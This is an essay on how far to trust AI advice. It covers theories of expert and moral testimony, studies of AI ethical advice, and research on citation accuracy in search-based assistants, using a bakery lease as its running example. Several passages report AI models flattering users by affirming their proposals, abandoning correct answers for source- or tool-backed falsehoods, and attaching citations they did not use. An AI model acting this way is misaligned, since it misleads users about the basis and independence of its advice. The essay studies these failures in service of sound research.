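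The researchers tested whether people combine source and content in roughly this way. In one experiment, 97 sixth-form students read short dialogues, including one about whether a drug was safe. The speaker had read, either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email, that one experiment or fifty had found no side effects. The students thought the listener should be more convinced by fifty experiments than by one, and by *Science* than by the email. Together, the two factors had a greater effect than the sum of their separate effects, as the model predicted.

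Another experiment measured people's own beliefs. It began by showing 120 Cardiff University undergraduates a slogan for an energy drink called FIZZ. They rated from 0 to 10 how sure they were that it would increase their energy levels. Each student then read one of three messages recommending the drink:

- The strong message gave the drink's sugar content and reported that a new ingredient had improved athletes' speed by 6% and endurance by 7% in independent tests.
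- The weaker message relied on praise from a football team, a tennis player and a tester.
- The very weak message was mostly about the drink's bubbles and its name.

Half the students read that their message came from an independent consumer watchdog, and the other half read that it came from a circular email. Twenty students saw each combination, and all of them then rated the drink again.

The source made a significant difference only to the weaker message, which changed beliefs more when it came from the watchdog. Students could see that bubbles are a poor argument without the watchdog's help. Even after reading the strong message from the watchdog, they gave an average rating of only 7.6, which may mean that ratings were levelling out.

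The results fit the Bayesian model, but they are a weak test of it, because the model allows a source to matter more or less depending on how convincing the message already is, and groups of twenty are small enough to hide a real difference. If the source truly made no difference to how convincing the strong message was, that would be worrying, because the students had no way to check the test results in the email. Precise figures may have distracted them from asking who supplied the figures. *The Appeal to Expert Opinion* (Harris, Hahn and colleagues, 2015) later reported two experiments in which people's ratings of claims backed by an expert also broadly matched a Bayesian model.

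If an argument made the speaker's authority irrelevant, a full explanation would make an expert and a layperson equally believable. Tešić and Hahn (2023), in *The impact of explanations as communicative acts on belief in a claim*, tested how close ordinary explanations come to this. They gave 959 people five dialogues in which either an expert or a layperson made a claim, such as that quarantines had ended the Black Death. Some participants also read an explanation, for example that people had stayed away from infected individuals, rats and fleas. Explanations raised average confidence in the laypeople's claims from 49 to about 60 out of 100, and in the experts' claims from about 65 to 70, reducing the gap from about 16 points to 10.

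Some gap was reasonable, since each explanation just added a few more claims that participants mostly had to take on trust. Explanations also made speakers seem more reliable. Inferring reliability from an explanation is safer with people than with language models, and Magnus makes a similar point about style.

### Walton's critical questions

Douglas Walton, who studied everyday argument, offered a rival account that needs no probabilities. Walton (2014), in *On a razor's edge*, recommends questioning experts over simply deciding whether to trust them. An appeal to an expert is an argument with two premises. One is that the source is an expert in the relevant subject, and the other is that the source asserts the claim. Together they support the claim only provisionally, because new information can undermine the argument even if both premises remain true. Walton lists six critical questions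 that a layperson can ask:

1. **Expertise:** How credible is the source as an expert?
2. **Field:** Does the claim belong to the source's field?
3. **Opinion:** What did the source actually say that implies the claim?
4. **Trustworthiness:** Is the source personally reliable?
5. **Consistency:** Does the claim fit with what other experts say?
6. **Backup evidence:** Does the source have evidence for it?

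A critical question can weaken an argument without showing that its conclusion is false. Walton borrows an example from the philosopher John Pollock, in which an object looks red and you then learn that a red light is shining on it. The object may still be red, but the way it looks no longer gives you a reason to think so. Similarly, if the consultant who forecast good sales for the new bakery turns out to specialise in airports, the sales may still be good, but the owner can't infer that from the forecast.

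People can keep asking such questions forever, so Walton also considers who has to provide evidence. In Carneades, a computer system for modelling arguments, that depends on the question. If a critic asks what evidence the expert has, the person relying on the expert must provide some or the argument fails. But a critic who suggests that the expert is unreliable, or that other experts disagree, has to support the suggestion.

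This is a sensible way to treat human experts whose training and reputation give some reason to presume they are reliable, but it suits an AI assistant's untested sales forecast less well. The owner should be able to ask about the assistant's record without first producing evidence that the record is poor.

The philosopher Moti Mizrahi thinks that arguments from expert opinion are weak even when their premises are true, and cites research in which experts were only slightly more accurate than chance. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, he objects that virtually every version of the argument, including Walton's, assumes that an expert's judgement is evidence. The Bayesian account does not assume this. It counts an expert's judgement as evidence for a claim only if experts make such claims more often when they are true than when they are false. In a field where experts are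 barely more accurate than chance, the likelihood ratio will be close to 1, so an expert's judgement will be weak evidence.

Walton's questions are easier to use than Bayes' theorem, since the owner can put them to an assistant without estimating probabilities. But they don't measure how much an answer should change the owner's mind. Walton holds that an argument gets stronger as its defender answers more of the questions adequately. An assistant can produce plausible answers to all six, so the owner still needs to know whether it would answer just as well if its recommendation were wrong. *Towards an empirically informed normative Bayesian scheme based* (2022) combines the two approaches by using research on expert performance to revise Walton's questions and then building them into a Bayesian model.

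### Whether a cited source is a premise

Walton treats citing a source as a form of argument. Suppose the assistant recommends signing partly because most second shops survive for five years, and cites a trade association's report. The citation adds two premises, that the report contains this finding and that the association is reliable about shop closures. Together they support the survival claim, which is a premise in the argument for signing. That argument also assumes that the claim applies to bakeries like this one.

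The owner can check the first premise by opening the report. The report may also explain how the association counted closures and which shops it left out, and the more of this the owner can judge, the less the association's reputation matters. But who wrote a source still matters after someone has read it. A comment in *midtermist12's quick takes*, an online forum discussion, gives the example of a psychology paper by a researcher known for faking data. Even careful readers should be more sceptical of its findings than if someone else had written the same paper, because its argument depends on the researcher having really collected the data, which readers can't see for themselves.

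*LLM-generated text is not testimony* (TsviBT, 2025) argues that two identical texts can deserve different responses, because the right response depends on the process that produced them. TsviBT mainly objects to people publishing a language model's text as if a person had written it, but the point also applies to advice. If an assistant tells the owner "I compared twelve similar streets", the statement is useful evidence only if the assistant made the comparison, and the owner can't tell from the sentence whether it did. A record of the assistant's searches would help the owner check.

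Yudkowsky's claim therefore holds for the parts of an argument that the owner can check. If the draft lease sets the rent at £2,000 a month for five years, the total is £120,000 whether an accountant or a chatbot did the multiplication.

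## Recommendations that depend on the user's values

After checking the facts about the lease, the bakery owner still has to make value judgments, such as how bad it would be to lose the money and what it would be fair to ask of family and staff. An assistant that just says "sign" makes these judgments for the owner without stating them.

### How the same facts support opposite advice

Suppose that over the five years of the lease a successful second shop would gain the owner £60,000 and a failed one would lose £90,000. Let p be the probability of success. A risk-neutral owner, who cares equally about each pound gained or lost, should sign if

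p × 60,000 > (1 − p) × 90,000

This holds when p is above 90,000 / 150,000, or 60%. Another owner has a mortgage and two children, and counts each pound lost as heavily as two pounds gained. For this owner, failure counts as a £180,000 loss, so p must be above 180,000 / 240,000, or 75%.

If the assistant estimates a 65% chance of success (how far to trust that estimate is a separate question), it should give the two owners opposite advice. The risk-neutral owner gains £7,500 on average by signing. For the cautious owner, who gives losses more weight, the same calculation comes to minus £24,000. Neither owner is wrong about the facts. At 65%, the advice changes once an owner counts losses about 1.24 times as heavily as gains, so even a mild dislike of losing money reverses it.

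Other values can also change the threshold. Whether or not the new shop succeeds, running two shops might take up evenings that the owner would pay £20,000 to keep. Success would then be worth only £40,000 and failure would cost £110,000, so an otherwise risk-neutral owner would need a chance of success above 73%.

This is why a reliable verdict may not be enough. Imagine that 80 out of 100 owners facing these odds are risk-neutral and 20 count losses double. An assistant that told them all to sign would be right 80% of the time but wrong for every cautious owner. Those owners could not tell from the word "sign" that the advice suited only risk-neutral owners.

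When a shop owner asks whether to open a second shop, the assistant should say how heavily the owner would have to count losses for the recommendation to change, then ask how heavily they do count them. Few people can say offhand, but a concrete choice may help. Someone who would accept a coin toss that might lose £10,000 only if it might also win at least £20,000 is counting losses about twice as heavily as gains. That answer may not carry over to a loss large enough to close both shops, so the assistant should also ask what the owner would have to give up if the new shop failed.

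### Hills's argument that acting well takes understanding

Some philosophers think a bare verdict falls short on moral questions even when it is sure to be right. Most people would take a friend's word on whether animals can suffer, but many find it odd to take a friend's word that eating meat is wrong. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, calls a moral verdict without reasons "pure moral testimony". Her argument against relying on it goes roughly as follows:

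1. A morally worthy action is a right action done for the right reasons.
2. To act for the right reasons, a person needs moral understanding, which means grasping why the action is right.
3. This grasp consists of abilities.
4. People develop such abilities through practice, and testimony usually can't pass them on.
5. So someone who does the right thing only because another person said it was right has not performed a morally worthy action.

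The third premise covers six abilities. A person who understands why an action is right can follow someone else's explanation of it, explain it in their own words, reach the verdict from the reasons, and give the reasons when told the verdict. They can also do the last two in a similar but not identical case.

Hills illustrates the argument with Kant's example of two shopkeepers who give the right change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest. Hills adds a third who does so only because someone said it was right. This shopkeeper may mean well but isn't responding to what makes it right, and may not know what to do when a customer overpays for a wedding cake.

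Julia Markovits rejects the second premise. She argues that a patient who takes a medicine because a doctor recommends it has a good reason for taking it, and that a trustworthy adviser's word may be a good reason for acting too. Hills objects that this makes it hard to explain what the adviser has that the follower lacks.

In Hills's view, a virtuous person will still ask for advice and talk problems through, because weighing someone else's reasons is itself an exercise of understanding. People with poor moral judgement may do better to find someone who can tell them what to do, and then do it. In a 2009 paper, Hills called it unacceptable for mature adults to refuse to think about moral questions themselves, but later claimed that relying on pure moral testimony is typically less than ideal.

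### Sliwa's defence of moral testimony

*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) argues that taking someone's word on a moral question is no worse than taking it on any other question. In one of its cases, Tom and Sara are planning a wedding. Sara's family has offered to cover less than half the cost, and the couple wonder whether it would be fair to ask Tom's wealthier family for more. They ask a friend whose judgement they trust, and there seems to be nothing wrong with that.

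The couple could have two good reasons to defer to the friend. They may be biased, since they will have to pay whatever their parents don't, and the friend may be better at judging fairness, much as a doctor who has seen many X-rays is better at reading them. Thinking longer might even make things worse, because people with a stake in the answer can talk themselves out of good advice.

Sliwa has to explain why asking for moral advice seems wrong in other cases. In one, Sam sees a child drowning and phones a friend to ask whether saving the child is worth ruining an expensive suit. Sliwa says this is disturbing because Sam needs to ask. With eating meat, thoughtful people disagree so much that one friend's word isn't reliable. People also sometimes ask for advice so they can blame the adviser later. All of these problems arise outside ethics too. For example, the owner of a disputed Monet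 can't settle whether it is genuine by believing one of the experts.

Sliwa also doubts that testimony hinders understanding. A friend who says that an action is wrong because it is cruel passes on a reason along with the verdict. Hills can reply that someone may be able to repeat a reason without being able to apply it to the next case. Hills accepts that Sliwa's factors explain some of the oddity of moral testimony, but says it is still disputed whether they explain all of it. In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Sliwa adds that Hills's list of abilities can't account for what people learn from first-hand experience. Someone who has lost a business may know something about failure that an explanation wouldn't convey.

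The blog post *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013) grants that testimony gives us knowledge at best, and that understanding is valuable in ways that knowledge alone is not, but it sensibly does not treat this as a reason to disregard reliable testimony. A person can accept an answer before working out the reasons for it.

How much of this applies to the lease depends on which question the owner is asking. If the question is whether it is fair to put the first shop's staff at risk without telling them, an outsider may well judge better, because the owner has a stake in the answer. Sliwa's defence could then apply to an assistant whose moral judgement was known to be good. But nobody is better placed than the owner to decide how much weight to give losses, because that depends on what the owner cares about. An assistant can still help by describing what failure would involve, since the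 owner may be underestimating how bad it would be.

### Jäger's Socratic authority

Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, objects to accounts of authority like Grundmann's because they would have people stop relying on their own reasons, which may be good. Such accounts also fit badly with the aims of good teachers, who usually hope their pupils will see where they went wrong and why, instead of replacing their own reasons with the teacher's opinion.

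Jäger describes an alternative called Socratic authority. A Socratic authority helps people understand a subject, which means grasping how its parts are connected, including how much each reason counts for or against a conclusion. It does this by giving people new reasons and showing them where their existing ones belong. Like Plato's Socrates, it may not know the answer itself.

That makes the model useful for unsourced advice. The assistant can help the owner sort out the considerations without knowing whether the shop will succeed. The first shop's takings affect the probability of success, and the lost evenings affect what success would be worth. The £1,000 the owner has already spent on a surveyor affects neither, since the money is gone either way. An owner who sees this can work through the decision again when the landlord lowers the rent, which is close to the ability that Hills describes.

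According to *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, some writers on AI similarly argue that AI moral advisers should encourage people to examine dilemmas and challenge their own assumptions, and should not act as arbiters. This approach isn't automatically neutral, because an assistant can steer the owner by choosing which considerations to raise, even if it gives no verdict.

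### How people rate moral advice from AI

In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) compared advice from GPT-4 with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. They used 20 dilemmas from the column and gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies so it could match the style. In a pilot study with 187 people, those who compared the two pieces of advice without knowing the source found GPT-4's more useful in 57% of choices. The figure was about 60% for the public, 55.5% for a small panel of academics and clergy, and 51% for MBA students. Only the public's figure differed significantly from an even split.

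The main study had 642 participants, each of whom considered five dilemmas.

| What participants saw | Choices in favour of AI |
|---|---|
| The dilemma only | 27.4% |
| Both pieces of advice, with their sources | 46.8% |
| Both pieces of advice, without their sources | 53.7% |

Seeing the advice seems to have made people much more willing to choose AI, but the two groups answered different questions. People who saw only the dilemma said whom they would prefer to ask, while people who also saw the advice said which advice was more useful. The effect of hiding the source is easier to isolate, because both groups in that comparison answered the same question about the same texts. In four of the dilemmas, people who had seen the advice were less likely to choose AI. Appiah had given clear directions in those cases, and GPT-4 had been more abstract.

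GPT-4o, a newer model than GPT-4, did somewhat better against the same columnist, Appiah. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* describes an experiment in which 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They judged GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced.

These ratings show what readers like, which may have little to do with whether the advice is right. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) found that 299 US adults preferred GPT-4's moral evaluations to those written by people. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributed the result to writing style. Well-written advice can also be inconsistent. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users'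 judgment* reports that an early ChatGPT gave advice both for and against sacrificing one life to save five, depending on how the researchers worded the question, and that this advice still influenced readers.

A newer model, ChatGPT-5.5, also gave different answers in different settings. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* reports the £97 donation experiment, in which the human advisers were other participants, not ethicists. When the researchers asked the model directly how to split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversations where it suggested an amount, the average was about £37, almost the same as the human advisers' £36. People rated the model as much more trustworthy than these advisers, by about 0.9 standard deviations. It affirmed what the user proposed in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers.

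The researchers think the model adapted to the user's perspective. An adviser may be right to do that on a question of values, as long as it says so. A user who took £37 to be the model's independent view of what is right would be misled.

People don't always prefer advisers who agree with them. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, measured the values of 121 people in the US and UK and then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers. One dilemma was whether to attend a friend's birthday party or stay at home and prepare for a work presentation. For a participant who put caring for others above achievement, the replies were:

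- go, because being there shows that you care
- go, because it will strengthen your reputation
- stay at home, because caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself.

Participants most often wanted to consult the adviser that used their own values to argue for the opposite decision. It got 40% of choices, compared with 31% for the adviser that matched both their values and their decision, and 29% for the one that matched only their decision. The researchers inferred each person's decision from the values questionnaire, so the "opposite" advice may sometimes have matched what the person wanted to do. The preference disappeared when participants chose advisers for new tasks. Participants turned down every adviser in 12% of choices about whom to consult, and in 38% of choices about whom to let act for them.

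In the replies, the researchers could draw a plausible case for either decision from either value. An assistant that tells the bakery owner "you care about your family, so sign" could as easily have said "so don't sign". A threshold is harder to use this way, because the owner's weights and the assistant's estimate together determine the answer.

### What developers tell their assistants to do

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks Claude to protect people's ability to reason for themselves. Claude should offer balanced perspectives where relevant, be wary of promoting its own views and respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. By default it should not volunteer opinions on hot-button issues, and it may decline to give one when asked. Anthropic also wants Claude to avoid deliberately vague answers, so Claude should not use balance as a reason to avoid answering a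 practical question, such as one about a lease.

OpenAI publishes similar rules in its Model Spec. Under the 2025 editions, the assistant may not steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, and it should describe the significant views fairly where people disagree. On subjective questions, it can state its assumptions and give a rationale. For the lease, the most important assumption to state would be how heavily the owner weighs losses.

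OpenAI also tells the assistant not to flatter users or agree with them all the time. In the donation experiment, ChatGPT-5.5 affirmed the user's proposed split 87% of the time, which suggests that it doesn't always follow this rule, although there was often nothing wrong with the split.

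## What a citation shows, and what happens when no good source exists

Only the bakery owner can decide how much a loss would hurt, but many of the facts about the lease are in documents. An assistant can find those documents, base part of its answer on them and cite them so the owner can check them. How much the citations help depends on how the assistant produced them and whether anyone opens them.

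### From question to citation

Assistants that search the web mostly use retrieval-grounded generation, which means producing an answer from documents fetched for the question, usually with citations to them. Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Search Engines*, explain that the system adds the documents to the prompt and asks the model to answer from them. For the lease, the process might go like this:

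1. **Query:** The model turns the owner's question into search terms, such as the street's name and "footfall".
2. **Search:** A search engine finds pages that match the terms.
3. **Ranking:** The engine puts the pages in order of how well they seem to match.
4. **Selection:** The system keeps the top few pages, or short passages from them, and adds them to the prompt.
5. **Answer:** The model writes its answer, drawing on the passages and on whatever it learned in training.
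6. **Citation:** The model adds markers that point to passages, or the system adds them afterwards.

A mistake at one step carries over to the next, so if the search misses the council's footfall count, the model can't use it. When the model writes the citation markers itself, it predicts them the same way it predicts the rest of the text, so a marker may not point to the passage the sentence was based on.

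The owner sees only some of the pages the search found. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in real conversations ChatGPT cited 13.3% of the pages its searches returned, and DeepSeek cited 34.1%. Many of the other pages were probably irrelevant, but the owner can't tell whether any gave reasons against signing.

### Citation precision and recall

Attribution holds when a cited passage supports the claim that carries the citation. Citation precision is the share of an answer's citations that support their claims, and citation recall is the share of its claims that their citations fully support. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) credits Gao and colleagues with establishing both measures in 2023, in a benchmark called ALCE. The paper also points out that a polished answer can mix supported and unsupported claims, which a single verdict on the whole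 answer would hide.

Suppose the assistant's answer about the lease makes five claims:

| Claim | Citations | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The rent is £2,000 a month | The draft lease | Yes |
| About 6,000 people pass the shop on a typical Saturday | The council's count | Yes |
| Most second shops survive for five years | A trade association's report and a consultant's blog | Yes from the report, no from the blog |
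| The shop will break even in its second year | None | No |
| The owner should sign | None | No |

Three of the four citations support their claims, so precision is 75%. Three of the five claims have full support, so recall is 60%. The two unsupported claims are the forecast and the recommendation, which are what the owner wanted. Deleting them would raise recall to 100% but make the answer much less useful.

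The assistant could also attach the council's count to the forecast. A count of passers-by doesn't show when a shop will break even, so recall would stay at 60% and precision would fall to 60%. But a careless scorer might accept the count as support, which would put both measures at 80%.

Scoring is often automatic. In *AstaBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI research agents, a language model lists the claims in an answer, sorts each claim's citations into supporting and non-supporting, and decides whether the claim has full support. If the model can see only a reference's title, it counts the reference as supporting when the title suggests the paper is relevant. By that rule, a report called "When Second Shops Break Even" would count as supporting the forecast whatever it found.

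### Four questions to ask about a citation

Even with a high score, the owner needs to know whether the page exists, supports the claim and is reliable. It can also matter whether the model used the page to write the claim or attached it afterwards.

**Does the source exist?** *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the web addresses that ten AI systems cited. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the addresses didn't work. The paper classed a dead address as invented if the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy. By this test, 3% to 13% of all the addresses were invented, though some may have been real pages that the archive never saved. The rate was 10.7% for agents that carry out long research tasks and 4.8% for models that do a simpler search.

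Dead links are fairly easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three newer models a tool for testing links, the share of dead links in their answers fell below 1%. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) describes tests of older models (GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4) on scholarly references, in which error rates fell from over 70% to under 50% as the models improved.

**Does it support the claim?** Errors are much more common here. For *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues had 14 models write research reports and compared each citation with the page it linked to. For the eleven leading models, at least 94% of the links worked and more than 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the specific claim only 39% to 77% of the time. More searching lowered this rate. When the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the rate fell from 79% to 17%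 for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

Those figures may be too harsh. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the researchers applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, whether or not it was intended to cover them. They also counted a claim as unsupported if the automated check was inconclusive.

Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, found a lower error rate on questions more like the bakery owner's. They asked ten models 11,200 questions from online forums where people seek practical help with subjects such as law, medicine and personal finance. Of the 761,495 citations they could evaluate, 30.6% misrepresented the cited page. Rates for individual models ranged from 12.3% to 44.9%. Most citations had either full support or none.

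Journalists from 22 public broadcasters also found serious sourcing problems in 31% of more than 3,000 answers to news questions, according to the EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025). That is a share of answers, so it isn't directly comparable with Seo and colleagues' share of citations. In the original ALCE tests, even the best systems gave complete supporting citations for only about half of their answers. Today's strongest assistants are newer than any of the models in these studies and may do better.

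Onweller and colleagues and Seo and colleagues both used language models to do the checking, and these models can miss errors. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested how well models catch bad legal citations. The models nearly always noticed when a citation named the wrong case. When it named the right case but the wrong passage, they caught only 36.5% to 60.6% of the hardest errors in court opinions, often because they assumed that a passage on the same topic supported the claim. However, Seo and colleagues compared their checker with human judges and found that the two mostly agreed.

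A page can support a claim and still be wrong. Seo and colleagues judged that 27.1% of citations led to a type of source unsuited to the question, such as a personal blog cited for medical advice. Blogs and social media supplied 29.2% of all citations, companies 21.1%, official institutions 17.5%, and research 8.8%. The models that chose better sources tended to represent them less accurately. GPT-5 cited unsuitable sources 8.0% of the time and misrepresented the page 42.3% of the time, compared with 30.1% and 12.3% for Claude Haiku.

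Judging a page by its type is crude, since an experienced baker's blog may be more useful to the owner than an official guide to starting a business. Another AI system may also have written the page. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) mentions an audit by Allaham and Diakopoulos in which about 16% of the sources cited by four AI search engines were AI-generated.

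*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) tests whether small models use the sources they cite when answering questions from five passages. Khan and Bhuyan copied four words from a model's answer into a passage that the model hadn't cited, then asked the question again. In one case, the model had said that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, even though the Ledger article was still available.

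The citation moved in this way for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. Models with extra training in searching for correct answers did no better. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) had reported in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that models may not have relied on the source for up to 57% of citations, but they didn't check how often a model would cite the altered passage without the added words. That check matters because, in one version of the test, having already cited the altered passage for another sentence was enough to make models cite it again 79% to 90% of the time.

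The altered cartoon summary contained part of the answer. The test therefore shows that some citations depend on matching words, but not necessarily that the model ignored the original source.

*Cited but Unused* (2026) tested this more directly by changing a fact in every passage that stated it, so a model that still gave the original fact must have been answering from memory. Llama-3.1-8B put a citation on 94% of the claims it made from memory and on 98% of those it took from the passages. The likelihood ratio is 98/94, or about 1.04, so a citation from this model is almost no evidence that the claim came from the documents.

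If the owner opens the lease and finds the rent there, it hardly matters whether the model used that page. It matters more for a claim such as "the street suits a bakery", because a model that reached this conclusion before looking for support may have ignored pages that contradicted it.

### How citations affect trust

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether citations make people trust an answer more. The researchers asked 303 people to put ten questions of their choice to a chatbot and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers, which the researchers cut to three sentences. Participants saw no citations, one or five. The citations were either the top search results for the text of the answer or random pages that had come up for other people's questions.

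Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random, though they trusted answers with relevant citations more. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. Even the relevant citations had played no part in producing the answers, because the researchers searched for them afterwards.

Participants could see a citation's web address by moving the mouse over it, which the researchers counted as checking. They checked 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or just under 10%. Participants had less trust in the answers they checked. Doubt may have led them to check, as the researchers think, or they may have become doubtful after seeing an odd-looking address. When participants checked random citations, they gave the answers an average rating of 7.55, about the same as the 7.73 for answers with no citations.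 There were few such answers, so the researchers could have missed a small difference.

The experiment measured trust and didn't test whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones. Still, if a random link can make an answer seem more trustworthy, the owner's increased confidence on seeing a citation is poor evidence that the claim is true, and the owner has to open the page to check it.

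### How often people open citations

People rarely open the sources an AI cites. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) tracked people's use of Google and found that on pages with an AI Overview, the summary that Google's AI writes above the search results, they clicked on a source cited in the summary in only 1% of visits. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to these pages, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

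People using chatbots may check references a little more. In a user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), ChatGPT's users hovered over about 22% of references and clicked on about 12%, the most for any system. Users were mostly satisfied with their answers, even on systems whose references were less accurate.

Someone deciding whether to sign a five-year lease has more reason to check a citation's source than someone looking up a recipe. But if only one reader in a hundred opens the source, a citation that doesn't support its claim can mislead the other 99.

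The way an AI assistant displays its sources can help people use them better. In *Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026), 372 people wrote short essays with help from an assistant that displayed its sources in one of four ways. As the number of citations grew, people who saw the sources in a panel beside the matching text scored higher for critical thinking than those who had to hover, scroll down or open a list. But participants had to cite at least four sources, so the experiment doesn't show that a side panel would get ordinary users to look at the sources.

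Showing exactly what a citation supports may also help. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), experiment participants could inspect the steps behind an AI system's claims about website data. This tended to raise their confidence in correct claims, and it lowered their confidence in incorrect ones if the system also highlighted inconsistencies. The bakery owner could inspect a calculation from the first shop's sales data in the same way.

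### When the documents don't contain the answer

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study by researchers at Google and two universities, examined what models do when a search doesn't return enough information. In the study, retrieved material is sufficient if it contains enough information to give a plausible answer to the question. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient to say which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient.

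By this definition, material can be sufficient but wrong, because the researchers wanted a test they could apply without knowing the right answer. The lease and the footfall count aren't sufficient for a five-year sales forecast. Adding the letting agent's sales projection would make them sufficient, even though the agent earns a commission. A test for sufficiency therefore can't replace checking whether a source is reliable.

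When the documents didn't contain enough information, models often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Having documents also seemed to make them decline less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. The researchers suggest that any material at all may make models more confident.

But models also answered correctly in 35% to 62% of the cases where the material was insufficient. Sometimes the model had learned the answer in training, sometimes the documents supplied one missing fact, and sometimes it guessed right on a yes-or-no question. Declining whenever the material was insufficient would have lost all of these answers. Combining the test for sufficiency with the model's own estimate that it was right worked better. At some settings, it raised the share of the model's answers that were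 correct by up to 10 percentage points.

Documents often answer only part of a question, as in the lease example. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) tested how models handle this, using three-part questions about subjects such as immigration and university admissions. In most cases, the reference material lacked the answers to one or two parts. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the missing parts, and Llama 3.1 8B did so on 90%. Adding an instruction to answer only from the material and say when it didn't cover something reduced these rates to 0% and 6%.

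The instruction didn't stop the models from overstating what the material said. For example, "most programmes require 6.5" on an English test became "the score needed is 6.5". Even with the instruction, a stronger checking model found added or exaggerated claims in 17% of Claude's answers to the covered parts and 19% of Llama's. The pilot had only 30 cases, and Mohammadi and the checking models often disagreed about which answers went too far. But this kind of error matters particularly in advice, because an owner who reads "second shops survive" instead of "most second shops survive" may never ask about the ones that closed.

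The choice of search method can make it easier for a model to notice that an answer is missing. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) reports tests in which researchers removed the passages that answered each question. The model gave wrong answers 8.3% of the time when it searched for exact combinations of words, and 12.8% of the time when it used a method that also returned loosely related passages. The researchers think repeated failed searches gave the model a clearer sign that the answer wasn't there.

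### Conflicting documents and data voids

According to Mohammadi's summary of the results in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), telling small models to decline worked well when evidence was missing but not when it was misleading. The paper describes a test in which the models got one passage with a plausible wrong answer and four with no answer. Mohammadi also mentions a benchmark by Zhang and Wu in which models answered too readily when the evidence conflicted.

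On the lease, the council might count 6,000 passers-by on a Saturday while the letting agent reports 11,000. The assistant should give both figures and look for an explanation, such as the agent having counted in December. It should also say whether the difference affects the recommendation. Suppose 2% of passers-by will buy something and the shop needs 150 customers on a Saturday. The council's figure gives 120 customers, which is too few, while the agent's gives 220. If the shop needed only 100, the owner could ignore the disagreement.

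An assistant that cites only the agent's survey would hide this problem, even though the citation would pass every attribution check. Averaging the two counts would also hide it. The average of 8,500 passers-by gives 170 customers, which looks like enough, but neither source reported that count.

Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined the term "data void" for search terms that return little or no good information. Search engines rank pages relative to each other, so one comes top even when all of them are bad. A search for the likely profits of a second bakery might return mostly pages from companies that sell franchises, fit out shops or lend money, all of which benefit if the owner expands. People can also fill a void deliberately by publishing pages for a phrase that nobody else has written about.

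The audits of cited sources don't measure data voids directly. But Seo and colleagues found that half of all citations lead to blogs, social media or companies, and for some of those questions there were probably few other sources. The owner can't see this from the answer, because a citation looks the same whether the page was the best of ten good ones or the best of ten bad ones. An assistant could help by saying what it searched for and what kind of sources it failed to find.

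### False claims from a tool or a credible source

A poor page can do more damage if the assistant treats search results as authoritative. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (October 2026), Shapira, Cheng and Orgad tested four leading models, two from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5) and two from OpenAI (the Luna and Terra versions of GPT-5.6). They started with multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly. The researchers then added a statement backing a plausible wrong answer and varied the statement's supposed source.

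The models switched to the wrong answer far more often when it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a reference work, than when it came from the user. They were particularly likely to follow an answer from a lookup tool, and most followed it nearly as often when the user merely said that a tool had returned it. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of past accuracy. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answers followed the source more often than the user.

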